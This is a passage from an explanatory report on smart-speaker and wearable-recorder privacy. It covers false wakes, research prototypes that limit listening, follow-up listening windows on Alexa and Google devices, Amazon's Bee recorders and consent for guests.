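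These devices use three kinds of evidence to spot a false wake:

- **Uncertainty in the transcript.** A real request, such as "Siri, what time is it?", usually has one obvious transcript. Background noise or half-heard talk produces several that compete.
- **The sound itself.** A second model ignores the words and works from acoustic clues such as intonation and background speech. Apple added it because a speech recogniser that has seen the wake phrase in so much of its training data tends to find it where nobody said it.
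- **The meaning.** A third model reads the transcript and judges whether the speaker was addressing an assistant. It can reject "Let's go grab lunch", and it also looks for sentences that mention Siri without calling it.

The model of meaning could in principle ignore a newsreader who says "Amazon", because it judges how the word is used in the sentence. It is also the hardest of the three to get right. The large language model in Samsung's 2026 experiment caught 55 percent of the unintended activations, well short of the nine in ten in the example. It could reject fewer genuine requests only by catching fewer unintended activations. It would probably do better on the easier audio of an ordinary home, but this stage clearly has the threshold trade-off too.

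Full speech recognition on the speaker would allow a stricter rule. Schönherr and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the device transcribe what follows the wake word and look for a command or question. If it finds one, it uploads only the short clip of the wake word for the server to check. If the server confirms the wake word, the device sends the request as text or sound. When "a lesson" wakes the speaker during the conversation about dementia, the device finds no command in the words that follow and sends nothing.

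Conversation that resembles a command would still get through. People say "call her tomorrow" and "play it again" to each other, and a program that reads only the words cannot tell who they were meant for. But the proposal goes further than the local option Amazon withdrew in 2025, which presumably sent Amazon the text of accidental requests too.

The hardware is no longer much of an obstacle. Google put a speech recogniser that worked without the internet on a phone in 2019, and a French company, Snips, had by then described a speaker that ran entirely offline. On 28 October 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced a $99.99 Echo Dot whose processor has a section for running AI on the device. Amazon says that this "sharpens conversational detection" and filters out background noise, but it gives no figures for false or missed wakes and does not say whether the speaker uses the extra power to reject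 more sounds before sending them. A more capable chip could equally make Alexa respond more readily, so the price and processor alone do not show that the new Echo Dot is better for privacy.

### Looking at the speaker, or talking towards it

People usually look at the person they are talking to and raise their voices to be heard across a room. In *Listen Only When Spoken To*, Mhaidli, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) built a speaker that needs one of these cues as well as the wake word. One version turned on its main microphone only when a depth camera detected somebody's head turned towards it. Another did so only when a simple loudness sensor measured a voice above a set level, so quiet talk at the table would not reach the wake-word detector.

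The researchers first checked whether the extra signal made the speaker harder to use. Ten students stood between 1.5 and 4.5 metres from the speaker and said "Alexa, flip a coin" until it answered. The prototype needed about as many attempts with the new controls as without them. A commercial Echo Dot did better than any version of the prototype, which the researchers attributed to its better microphones and software. They recruited only native English speakers because the prototype's software struggled with other accents.

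In a second experiment, nine pairs of people planned a meal, a trip or a film together. They had to ask the speaker some questions and keep other parts of the conversation from it. Each pair tried the gaze control, the loudness control and an ordinary mute button.

| | Gaze | Loudness | Mute button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private stretches with the microphone off (median) | 90 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
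| Usability score out of 100 | 50.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Ranked easiest to use, of 18 people | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Ranked most private, of 18 people | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The gaze control worked best, but people liked it least. Some complained that they did not want to look at the device while doing something else, and many disliked the camera. One felt that "now someone is always listening and seeing me". Looking at the speaker to check whether its microphone was off also turned the microphone on.

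The camera would add less to a speaker today, since some already have one. Amazon's October range includes an Echo Studio with a camera that can recognise a box of cereal somebody holds up and lets the owner check on the room from a phone. This makes a camera an uncomfortable privacy control, because it may stop the speaker from picking up a dinner conversation but can also let somebody away from home watch the people at the table.

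The experiment could not show whether either control prevents false wakes, because the speaker almost never woke by mistake, whatever the control. Two people planning a holiday for a few minutes probably had little reason to say anything like "Alexa". Mhaidli and colleagues point out that a television or an argument can be loud enough to turn on the microphone under the loudness control. A family would want to keep an argument private. The speaker would still have to detect the wake word before anything left the home, so this control protects privacy at least as well as an ordinary speaker does.

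*Speaker Orientation-Aware Privacy Control to Thwart Misactivation of Voice Assistants* (Zhang, Sabir and Das, 2023) describes HeadTalk, a system that uses the smart speaker's own microphones, rather than a camera, to work out which way a person is facing. A voice directed away from the device reaches it with a different pattern of reflections from the walls and furniture than a voice directed towards it. If the person is facing the device when they say the wake word, it behaves normally, and they can then look elsewhere. Otherwise the device sends nothing, but it keeps playing music.

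HeadTalk judged direction correctly 96 percent of the time on average, but less often in conditions that resemble a real living room:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person 1 metre away | 98 percent |
| Person 5 metres away | 93 percent |
| Person whose voice the system had not trained on | 89 percent |
| Television playing in the background | 83 percent |
| One week after training | 81 percent |
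| Trained in one room and used in another | 78 percent |
| Speaker completely hidden behind objects | 70 percent |

Some of these losses are easy to fix. Ten new samples of the person's voice raised the score after a week to 92 percent, and lifting the speaker 15 centimetres above the clutter brought it to 95 percent. The television is harder to deal with. If the system's errors at 83 percent were spread evenly, people would have to repeat 17 of every 100 calls, more than with the strictest setting in the invented table.

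HeadTalk's other check may be more useful. It tells a living person from a loudspeaker by the highest frequencies of the voice, which most loudspeakers reproduce differently. When set to make both kinds of error equally often, it mistook people for loudspeakers 2.6 percent of the time and loudspeakers for people 2.6 percent of the time. Sound from a loudspeaker caused every false wake in the laboratory studies of Schönherr and Dubois, so a filter this accurate might have prevented nearly all of them. It would not prevent false wakes caused by the family's own conversation, and Zhang and colleagues warn that better loudspeakers may eventually defeat it.

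Twenty graduate students tried HeadTalk, and 14 said they would probably or definitely use it at home. They rated its usability 77, against 75 for existing controls, a difference well within the margin of error for such a small group. One participant pointed out that people often talk to a speaker in the kitchen while their hands and eyes are on something else. Someone lying on a sofa or with limited movement would also have trouble facing the speaker, so a household that depends on hands-free use would need to be able to turn the feature off.

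### The mute button that people forget

Smart speakers on sale already have a button that turns off the microphone, which prevents false wakes entirely, but studies consistently find that owners seldom use it. Only two of Lau and colleagues' 17 users had pressed it. Mhaidli and colleagues' experiment suggests that habit and inconvenience explain part of this. Their participants had been explicitly told to keep some of the conversation private, sat next to the button, and had just learned how it worked. In four of the nine sessions, the pair still forgot to use it and left the microphone on during every private part of the conversation.

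Twelve of the same 18 people ranked the button the most private of the three controls, and several liked the red light and the feeling of being in charge. A control can therefore reassure people while failing to protect them. Outside the laboratory, where nobody gives instructions, participants would presumably forget the button more often. One who owned an Echo said, "I don't use the button at all."

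A speaker that listens only after someone presses a button protects privacy better than an ordinary speaker that people have to remember to mute. If they forget to press the button, the microphone stays off, and they find out as soon as they ask for the weather and get no answer. If they forget to mute an ordinary speaker, the microphone stays on. But the button removes hands-free use, which is most of what people buy the speaker for.

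Schönherr and colleagues suggested a compromise in which people mute the speaker by voice. Saying "Alexa, please start ignoring me" would put it into a privacy mode that sends nothing to the cloud, not even to verify the wake word. Saying "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa" would end it. Hardly anything on television sounds like the wake word three times in a row, so false wakes would be very rare, and people could use both commands without touching the speaker. The speaker could also enter the mode by itself at a set time, such as the dinner hour, so people would not have to remember to turn it on.

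The researchers described this mode but did not build or test it. It would help households that trust the maker and want fewer accidental recordings, but not people who suspect the speaker of recording in secret, because the microphone stays on and they would have to believe that the software was ignoring them.

### Cutting the power, or drowning out the microphone

Some devices let people stop a speaker from listening without relying on its maker. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), the final version of the study that found distrust of the mute button in American homes, describes two of them. PowerCut is a remote-controlled socket that cuts the speaker's power. Obfuscator sits beside the speaker and, when triggered by remote, jams its microphones with ultrasound, which people cannot hear.

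In *PowerCut and Obfuscator*, thirty people in 24 households tried the two devices and found both more convenient than the mute button, since a remote works from the sofa. But they also objected that a speaker takes time to restart after losing power. Some did not want another remote control or an ugly box on the shelf, and some worried about how ultrasound would affect their pets.

PowerCut also protects better than jamming, because a speaker without electricity cannot record unless it has a battery. Jamming works less dependably, depending on the type of microphone and the direction of the sound, and earlier experiments found that it sometimes failed to block private speech. But PowerCut makes people wait each time they want to use the speaker.

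*Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes another jammer that lets people keep using the speaker hands-free. It makes noise continuously and stops only when it detects the speaker's wake word. Its detector can make mistakes too, but a stray word would usually have to trigger both devices before the speaker could record the conversation.

### A switch that people can see

Do and colleagues wanted a microphone switch that people could see working, unlike the wiring inside an Echo. The ten people they interviewed, who had all refused a smart speaker for privacy reasons, wanted to confirm for themselves that the microphone was off.

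The resulting prototype, Candid Mic, is a separate, battery-free wireless microphone in a small hinged case. When somebody opens the lid, light falls on sensors that generate just enough electricity to run the microphone and turn a coloured patch from magenta to green. Closing the lid blocks the light. It also breaks the circuit, because the wires between the sensors and the microphone run through the hinge, where the user can see them separate.

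Sixteen people who worried about smart speakers tried Candid Mic and an Echo Dot, then rated their confidence that each microphone could not pick up sound when muted. Fourteen rated Candid Mic higher, one rated the Echo Dot higher, and one rated them equally. The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot. People who knew little about electronics could understand the idea, and one said that seeing the power disconnected "gives you more confidence".

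The prototype was too unreliable for people to carry around a room, so the researchers staged part of the demonstration. A hidden microphone picked up the participants' requests, and a colleague behind a one-way mirror passed them to Alexa, stopping when the lid closed. A concealed battery ran the coloured patch. The researchers told the participants afterwards. The staging does not invalidate the result, since the study measured trust in a design, but it means that 14 people put more trust in a visible gap in a circuit that had no effect on the microphone recording them. One participant had raised the possibility, saying of the disconnected wires that "potentially it could be deception".

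A visible switch therefore shows only that one microphone is off. It is still much stronger evidence than a red light, because a maker that wanted to cheat would have to hide a second microphone, which an engineer could find by opening a single unit. A spring holds Candid Mic's lid open until somebody closes it by hand, so a person who forgets leaves the microphone on, as with the mute button. An open lid is easier to notice than a missing red light, though.

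Do and colleagues conclude that no switch can remove all distrust, because several participants said they would remain suspicious of a manufacturer they did not trust even after inspecting its product. They suggest that Amazon or Google sell a speaker without a microphone, and that a firm that earns nothing from recordings sell the microphone separately. A household could then keep the assistant and choose which company to trust with the microphone, though it would still have to open the microphone's lid before making a request.

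## Whether listening without a wake word weakens the protection

While researchers were designing triggers that would open the microphone less often, Amazon and Google were adding features that keep it open after the assistant replies. When Amazon introduced one of these features, it argued that people don't keep repeating the names of friends and family in conversation because "it's not natural". Google says its version was among the features users most often asked for. Both companies also say their software can distinguish requests from household chatter. The features would also help people with weak or unusual voices, who have the most trouble with the wake word, because they would need to say it less often.

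Critics of always-on microphones have a strong reply, which is that a follow-up window complicates a simple rule. Many owners are wrong about how long recordings are kept or what the mute button does, but almost anybody can understand that the speaker sends nothing until somebody says the wake word. With a follow-up window, the speaker may also send what people say in the seconds after each answer if its software classifies the speech as meant for the speaker, and nobody in the room can see how it does this.

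### How a follow-up window works

Suppose a woman in her kitchen says, "Hey Google, when does the pharmacy close?" The detector recognises the wake word, the speaker streams her question, and the assistant answers. If the speaker has a follow-up window, it then keeps the microphone open and pulses its lights instead of going back to waiting for the wake word. If she asks, "And on Sunday?", the assistant answers and another window opens. If nobody speaks, the window closes.

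Google's window lasts about ten seconds, long enough for about 22 words at the pace of television dialogue, though the company's announcement describes it as "a few seconds". Amazon's lasted five seconds when it launched Follow-Up Mode in March 2018, according to MacRumors (2018). An undated TechRadar guide gives the same length and says people can ask any number of questions as long as the light stays on between them. Amazon's current help pages for the feature give no length.

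The table also includes Gemini Live, a longer kind of conversation that Google sells as part of a subscription.

| | Alexa+ Follow Up Mode | Gemini for Home Continued Conversation | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Amazon turns it on when the owner joins Alexa+ | Somebody who administers the home turns it on | Somebody says "Hey Google, let's chat" |
| Window after a reply | Five seconds in 2018, no current figure | About 10 seconds | Up to 15 seconds |
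| Signal | A visual indicator | Pulsing lights | Lights, and a chime at the start |
| Unavailable during | Calls, music and other media | Calls, media, ringing alarms and timers | Calls, media, ringing alarms and timers |
| How to end or disable it | By voice, on the device or in the Alexa app | In the Google Home app, under the home's settings | Say "Stop", or stay silent for 15 seconds |

Amazon's default is the more intrusive one. Joining Alexa+ automatically enables Follow Up Mode on every compatible Echo, and the mode stays on after the owner goes back to the old assistant unless somebody thinks to look for the setting. To turn it off in the app, the owner has to open the settings of each device, according to Amazon's *Turn Follow Up Mode On or Off*.

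Amazon was stricter with an earlier feature, Conversation Mode. Owners had to turn it on every time they wanted it, and it ended by itself if nobody made a request for a while. It ran on two Echo Show models, which are speakers with a screen and a camera.

Google leaves Continued Conversation off by default, but one person can now turn it on for the whole household. On the older Google Assistant, each person turned the feature on for themselves, and the assistant had to recognise their voice. On Gemini for Home, which gained the feature in April 2026, one administrator turns it on for every speaker and display in the home. Google lists this among the improvements in *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation*, noting that the feature works for everyone in the house, "including guests".

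The indicator light has also become harder to read. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues tested, a blue light meant that the device was sending sound to Amazon. During a follow-up window, the same blue ring could just mean that the microphone was open. Amazon now says its devices use separate signals for when people can speak without the wake word and when the device is recording audio to send. Conversation Mode made the difference fairly clear by showing a blue border around the screen while the mode was on and a light blue bar while it was sending a request. On a speaker without a screen, people have to learn the patterns of a few small lights, and a visitor won't have learned them. Owners of Google's speakers can also set them to play a sound at the start and end of each request, which a guest would at least hear.

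### Judging who is being addressed

A wake-word detector listens for one short pattern of sound without interpreting what people mean. Without a wake word, software has to judge whether a person was talking to the assistant or to somebody else, which Amazon admits "can be hard for AI". The software can use the sound of the voice, the context or a camera, each of which requires it to process different data.

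People often speak to a device differently than to each other, so the sound of a voice can help show whether speech is meant for the device. Software can measure such differences without working out the words. HeadTalk did this for the direction of a voice, though less accurately with a television on.

Context means the words themselves and whether they make sense as the next thing somebody would say to an assistant. To use it, the software has to transcribe whatever people say during the window, including what they say to each other, and interpret it to decide whether it was meant for the assistant. This is much closer listening than matching a sound pattern, even if it all happens on the device and the device deletes the result.

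A camera can show whether somebody is looking at the device. On compatible Echo Show models, people can interrupt Alexa mid-reply without the wake word, but only if they are in view of the camera and facing the screen. If the camera shutter is closed, they need the wake word to interrupt. Amazon does not require this visual check for ordinary follow-up requests, and most Echo speakers have no camera.

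Where the software judges whether a request is meant for Alexa matters as much as the evidence it uses. For Conversation Mode, Amazon promised to record and send only requests it determined were meant for Alexa, and to send no images or video. Amazon does not repeat that promise in its FAQ on Follow Up Mode, although Amazon's *What Is Follow Up Mode?* says the feature keeps the privacy protections customers expect.

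Amazon's servers also cannot catch mistakes in their usual way, because a follow-up request contains no wake word to check. They can still assess whether the words sound like a request, but the device has just made the same uncertain assessment. Amazon's FAQ on the feature does not describe any second check.

Back in the kitchen, the woman hears that the pharmacy closes at six. She turns to her husband and says, "You'd better go now, Mum has run out of her dementia tablets." She speaks within the follow-up window, in the same voice, from the same spot and on the same subject as her question. Nearly everything except the direction she is facing suggests a follow-up request.

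Amazon concedes that Alexa can make this mistake, and gives almost the same example, of somebody who asks a question and then talks to another person after the answer. Google tells users that they can end a conversation by talking to someone else, because the assistant "will know your conversation is over". But Google's announcement claims only that better detection of what it calls side-talk reduces "accidental responses". Amazon's account is easier to believe, given how poorly Samsung's filter separated the two kinds of speech in September 2026. Google's wording also omits that the speaker may already have sent the sound even when the assistant stays silent.

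### How many mistakes to expect

Neither company gives an error rate in its help pages or announcements for these features. The independent tests of 2019 and 2020 don't either, because they counted false wakes, which happen when a speaker is waiting for its wake word. The nearest independent evidence is Samsung's test of its filter. At its better setting, the filter missed 45 percent of unintended activations, though the test audio was unusually difficult.

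An Alexa device makes about 240 recordings a month, according to the figures in *Garner*. If the microphone stayed open for five seconds after each one, that would add roughly 20 minutes of listening a month, or 40 with Google's ten-second window. The true total is lower, because many requests are for music and the window doesn't open while music plays. By comparison, 2.4 false wakes of four seconds each come to about ten seconds.

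The protection depends on how often the software mistakes household talk for a request, because an open microphone does not by itself make a recording. If people talk to each other during a quarter of the 240 windows each month, that is 60 windows a month.

| Household talk mistaken for a request (invented rates, except the last) | Accidental recordings from 60 windows |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.6 a month |
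| 4 percent | 2.4 a month, equal to Amazon's figure for false wakes |
| 10 percent | 6 a month |
| 45 percent, as in Samsung's test | 27 a month |

An error rate of 4 percent would therefore double the number of accidental recordings, and a much higher rate would make follow-up windows the main source of such recordings. The number of windows is also growing. Amazon said in October 2026 that customers talk to the new Alexa two to three times more than before, although some of that increase comes from follow-up requests.

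Accidental recordings from a follow-up window may also reveal more than those from a false wake. A false wake records whatever people happen to be saying, often half a sentence about nothing in particular. A follow-up window opens just after someone has asked about a pharmacy, a bank or a train, when people in the room are likely to discuss the reason for asking.

A follow-up window, however, is much less of a surprise than a false wake. It normally opens only after somebody has deliberately used the speaker and everyone nearby has just heard it answer, which is better notice than a small light coming on during a film. The exception is a false wake that draws a reply, which would presumably open a window too, so one mistake could lead to a second.

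Alexa owners can estimate their own rate of unintended recordings without waiting for Amazon to publish one. They can look through their history for recordings that don't begin with the wake word and count how many were not meant for Alexa. If there are many, they can say "Alexa, turn off Follow Up Mode", and the only loss is that they must repeat the wake word for each follow-up request.

### Wearables that need no wake word

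Bee, a start-up that Amazon bought in 2025, makes small recorders that don't use a wake word. The wearer presses a button, a light comes on, and the device listens to the conversation and turns it into summaries, reminders and to-do lists. Amazon (2026) announced two new models on 15 October. Bee Frontier goes on a wristband or clips to clothes, and Bee Eclipse attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. They cost $75 and $100.

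A button gives the wearer a clearer boundary than a follow-up window does, because the software doesn't have to guess who is talking to whom. But Bee captures far more speech. Amazon presented it earlier in 2026 as something to wear throughout the day, and the Frontier's battery lasts up to a week. A typical false wake on a speaker captures about nine words, while an hour of talk at the pace of television dialogue contains nearly 8,000 words. The wearer can set Bee to turn off after five or fifteen minutes without sound, but a family dinner would seldom be quiet for that long.

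Amazon says that Bee processes audio as it arrives, then deletes it and never stores it. Bee keeps the resulting text for 14 days on the free plan and indefinitely on Bee Pro, which costs $11.99 a month or $99 a year and adds full transcripts.

Amazon also says that nobody else, including Amazon and Bee, can see a customer's transcripts and summaries unless the customer shares them. This is a stronger promise than it makes for Alexa recordings, some of which its employees still review. Bee uses Amazon's general *Privacy Notice*, which allows the company to use personal information for recommendations and for developing generative AI. That notice covers every Amazon service and does not necessarily contradict the narrower promise about Bee, but a wearer would have to read both to know what applies.

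Since October 2026, customers have been able to connect Bee to their Amazon accounts. Products they mention in conversation can then appear as suggestions on Amazon's home page and in Bee's apps. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations*, on the day of the announcement, that the feature works only for people who opt in and pay for Bee Pro.

People have long suspected, on little evidence, that their speakers turn conversations into shopping suggestions. On Bee, this is a paid feature. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations*, Eric Hal Schwartz called the idea "deeply unsettling" but accepted that a device that remembers appointments and promises could save people a lot of time. Wearers have to pay extra and connect an account, so hardly anybody will get shopping suggestions by accident, and it is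 difficult to see what more Amazon could ask of them.

### Reports of a speaker from OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is reportedly building a speaker with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Unlike with the Bee devices, the information comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources, so any detail may be wrong or may change before a launch.

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's speaker would have a camera, learn about the people using it and their surroundings, and go on sale in early 2027, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In July, Bloomberg reported that the speaker would have no screen and that parts of it would move on their own to make it seem alive, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026). Bloomberg also reported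 that it would use the owner's emails to build a profile of them, and run on a rechargeable battery so that people could carry it from room to room.

These descriptions neither mention a wake word nor rule one out. Requiring one would fit awkwardly with a device meant to behave like a companion and not, as Constantin puts it, like "an object waiting to be addressed". OpenAI could still build a lively device that ignores everything until somebody says its name.

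The battery would matter for privacy whatever the trigger is. For about half the users in Lau and colleagues' study, the first instinct was to unplug the speaker, but that would not stop one that can run on its battery. Owners would have to trust a switch or the software instead.

### Opting in on behalf of other people

Makers tend to treat privacy as settled once a user chooses to turn a feature on. That is about right for someone who lives alone and has no visitors, provided they actually chose the feature. Joining Alexa+ is a weak example of such a choice, because a person who wants a better assistant gets the open microphone along with it.

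Google lets people choose this setting, but one person decides for the whole home. A guest can't refuse, and may not know that the microphone stays open after an answer. Under the older Assistant, one person's choice did not turn the feature on for anybody else, but the assistant had to store a model of that person's voice to recognise them. A speaker could avoid this by comparing the voice in a follow-up request only with the voice that has just asked the question, and then deleting both. This would have stopped a guest's remark from counting as a request, though not the woman's own remark to her husband about the tablets.

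A host's choice to let the speaker keep listening after it answers carries some weight, since guests accept many of their hosts' arrangements. The speaker listens for only a few seconds, and everyone in the room can hear the answer that comes just before. If guests know about this period, they can wait until it ends before saying anything private, and the remaining intrusion is small.

The same defence does not work for Bee. Nobody says a wake word and nothing answers aloud, so the only notice is a small light on somebody's wrist or on the back of a phone, and the listening can last all evening. The text Bee keeps includes what other people say. In one of Amazon's examples, a user asks Alexa for the name of a book that a friend recommended. That is harmless, but a friend's account of a divorce would go into the same summary. Amazon says Bee prompts users to get permission from the people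 on a call each time they start recording. It is up to the wearer to ask, and the prompt Amazon describes would not help people talking around a table, because it is about calls.

Limitless, another company in the same business, rejected the idea that the wearer's choice is enough. It made the Pendant, a wearable recorder with a white light that shows when it is on, but stopped selling it after Meta bought the company in December 2025. In the customer help page *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording*, Liou wrote that the light alone "is not enough" and that users must tell everyone they want to record and get their consent first. Limitless had an interest in this rule because it made the customer responsible if somebody objected, and the company had no obvious way to check whether customers followed it.

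Limitless gave its Pendant a "consent mode" for new voices but left it off by default, according to press reports that Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, discussed in 2024. In the university's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*, Raicu called this "a troubling signal about respect for privacy" and argued that privacy should be the default. A recorder with such a mode switched on would be less convenient, because the wearer would have to ask whenever somebody new joined the conversation. It would also be the only design described here in which other people's consent changes what the microphone does.
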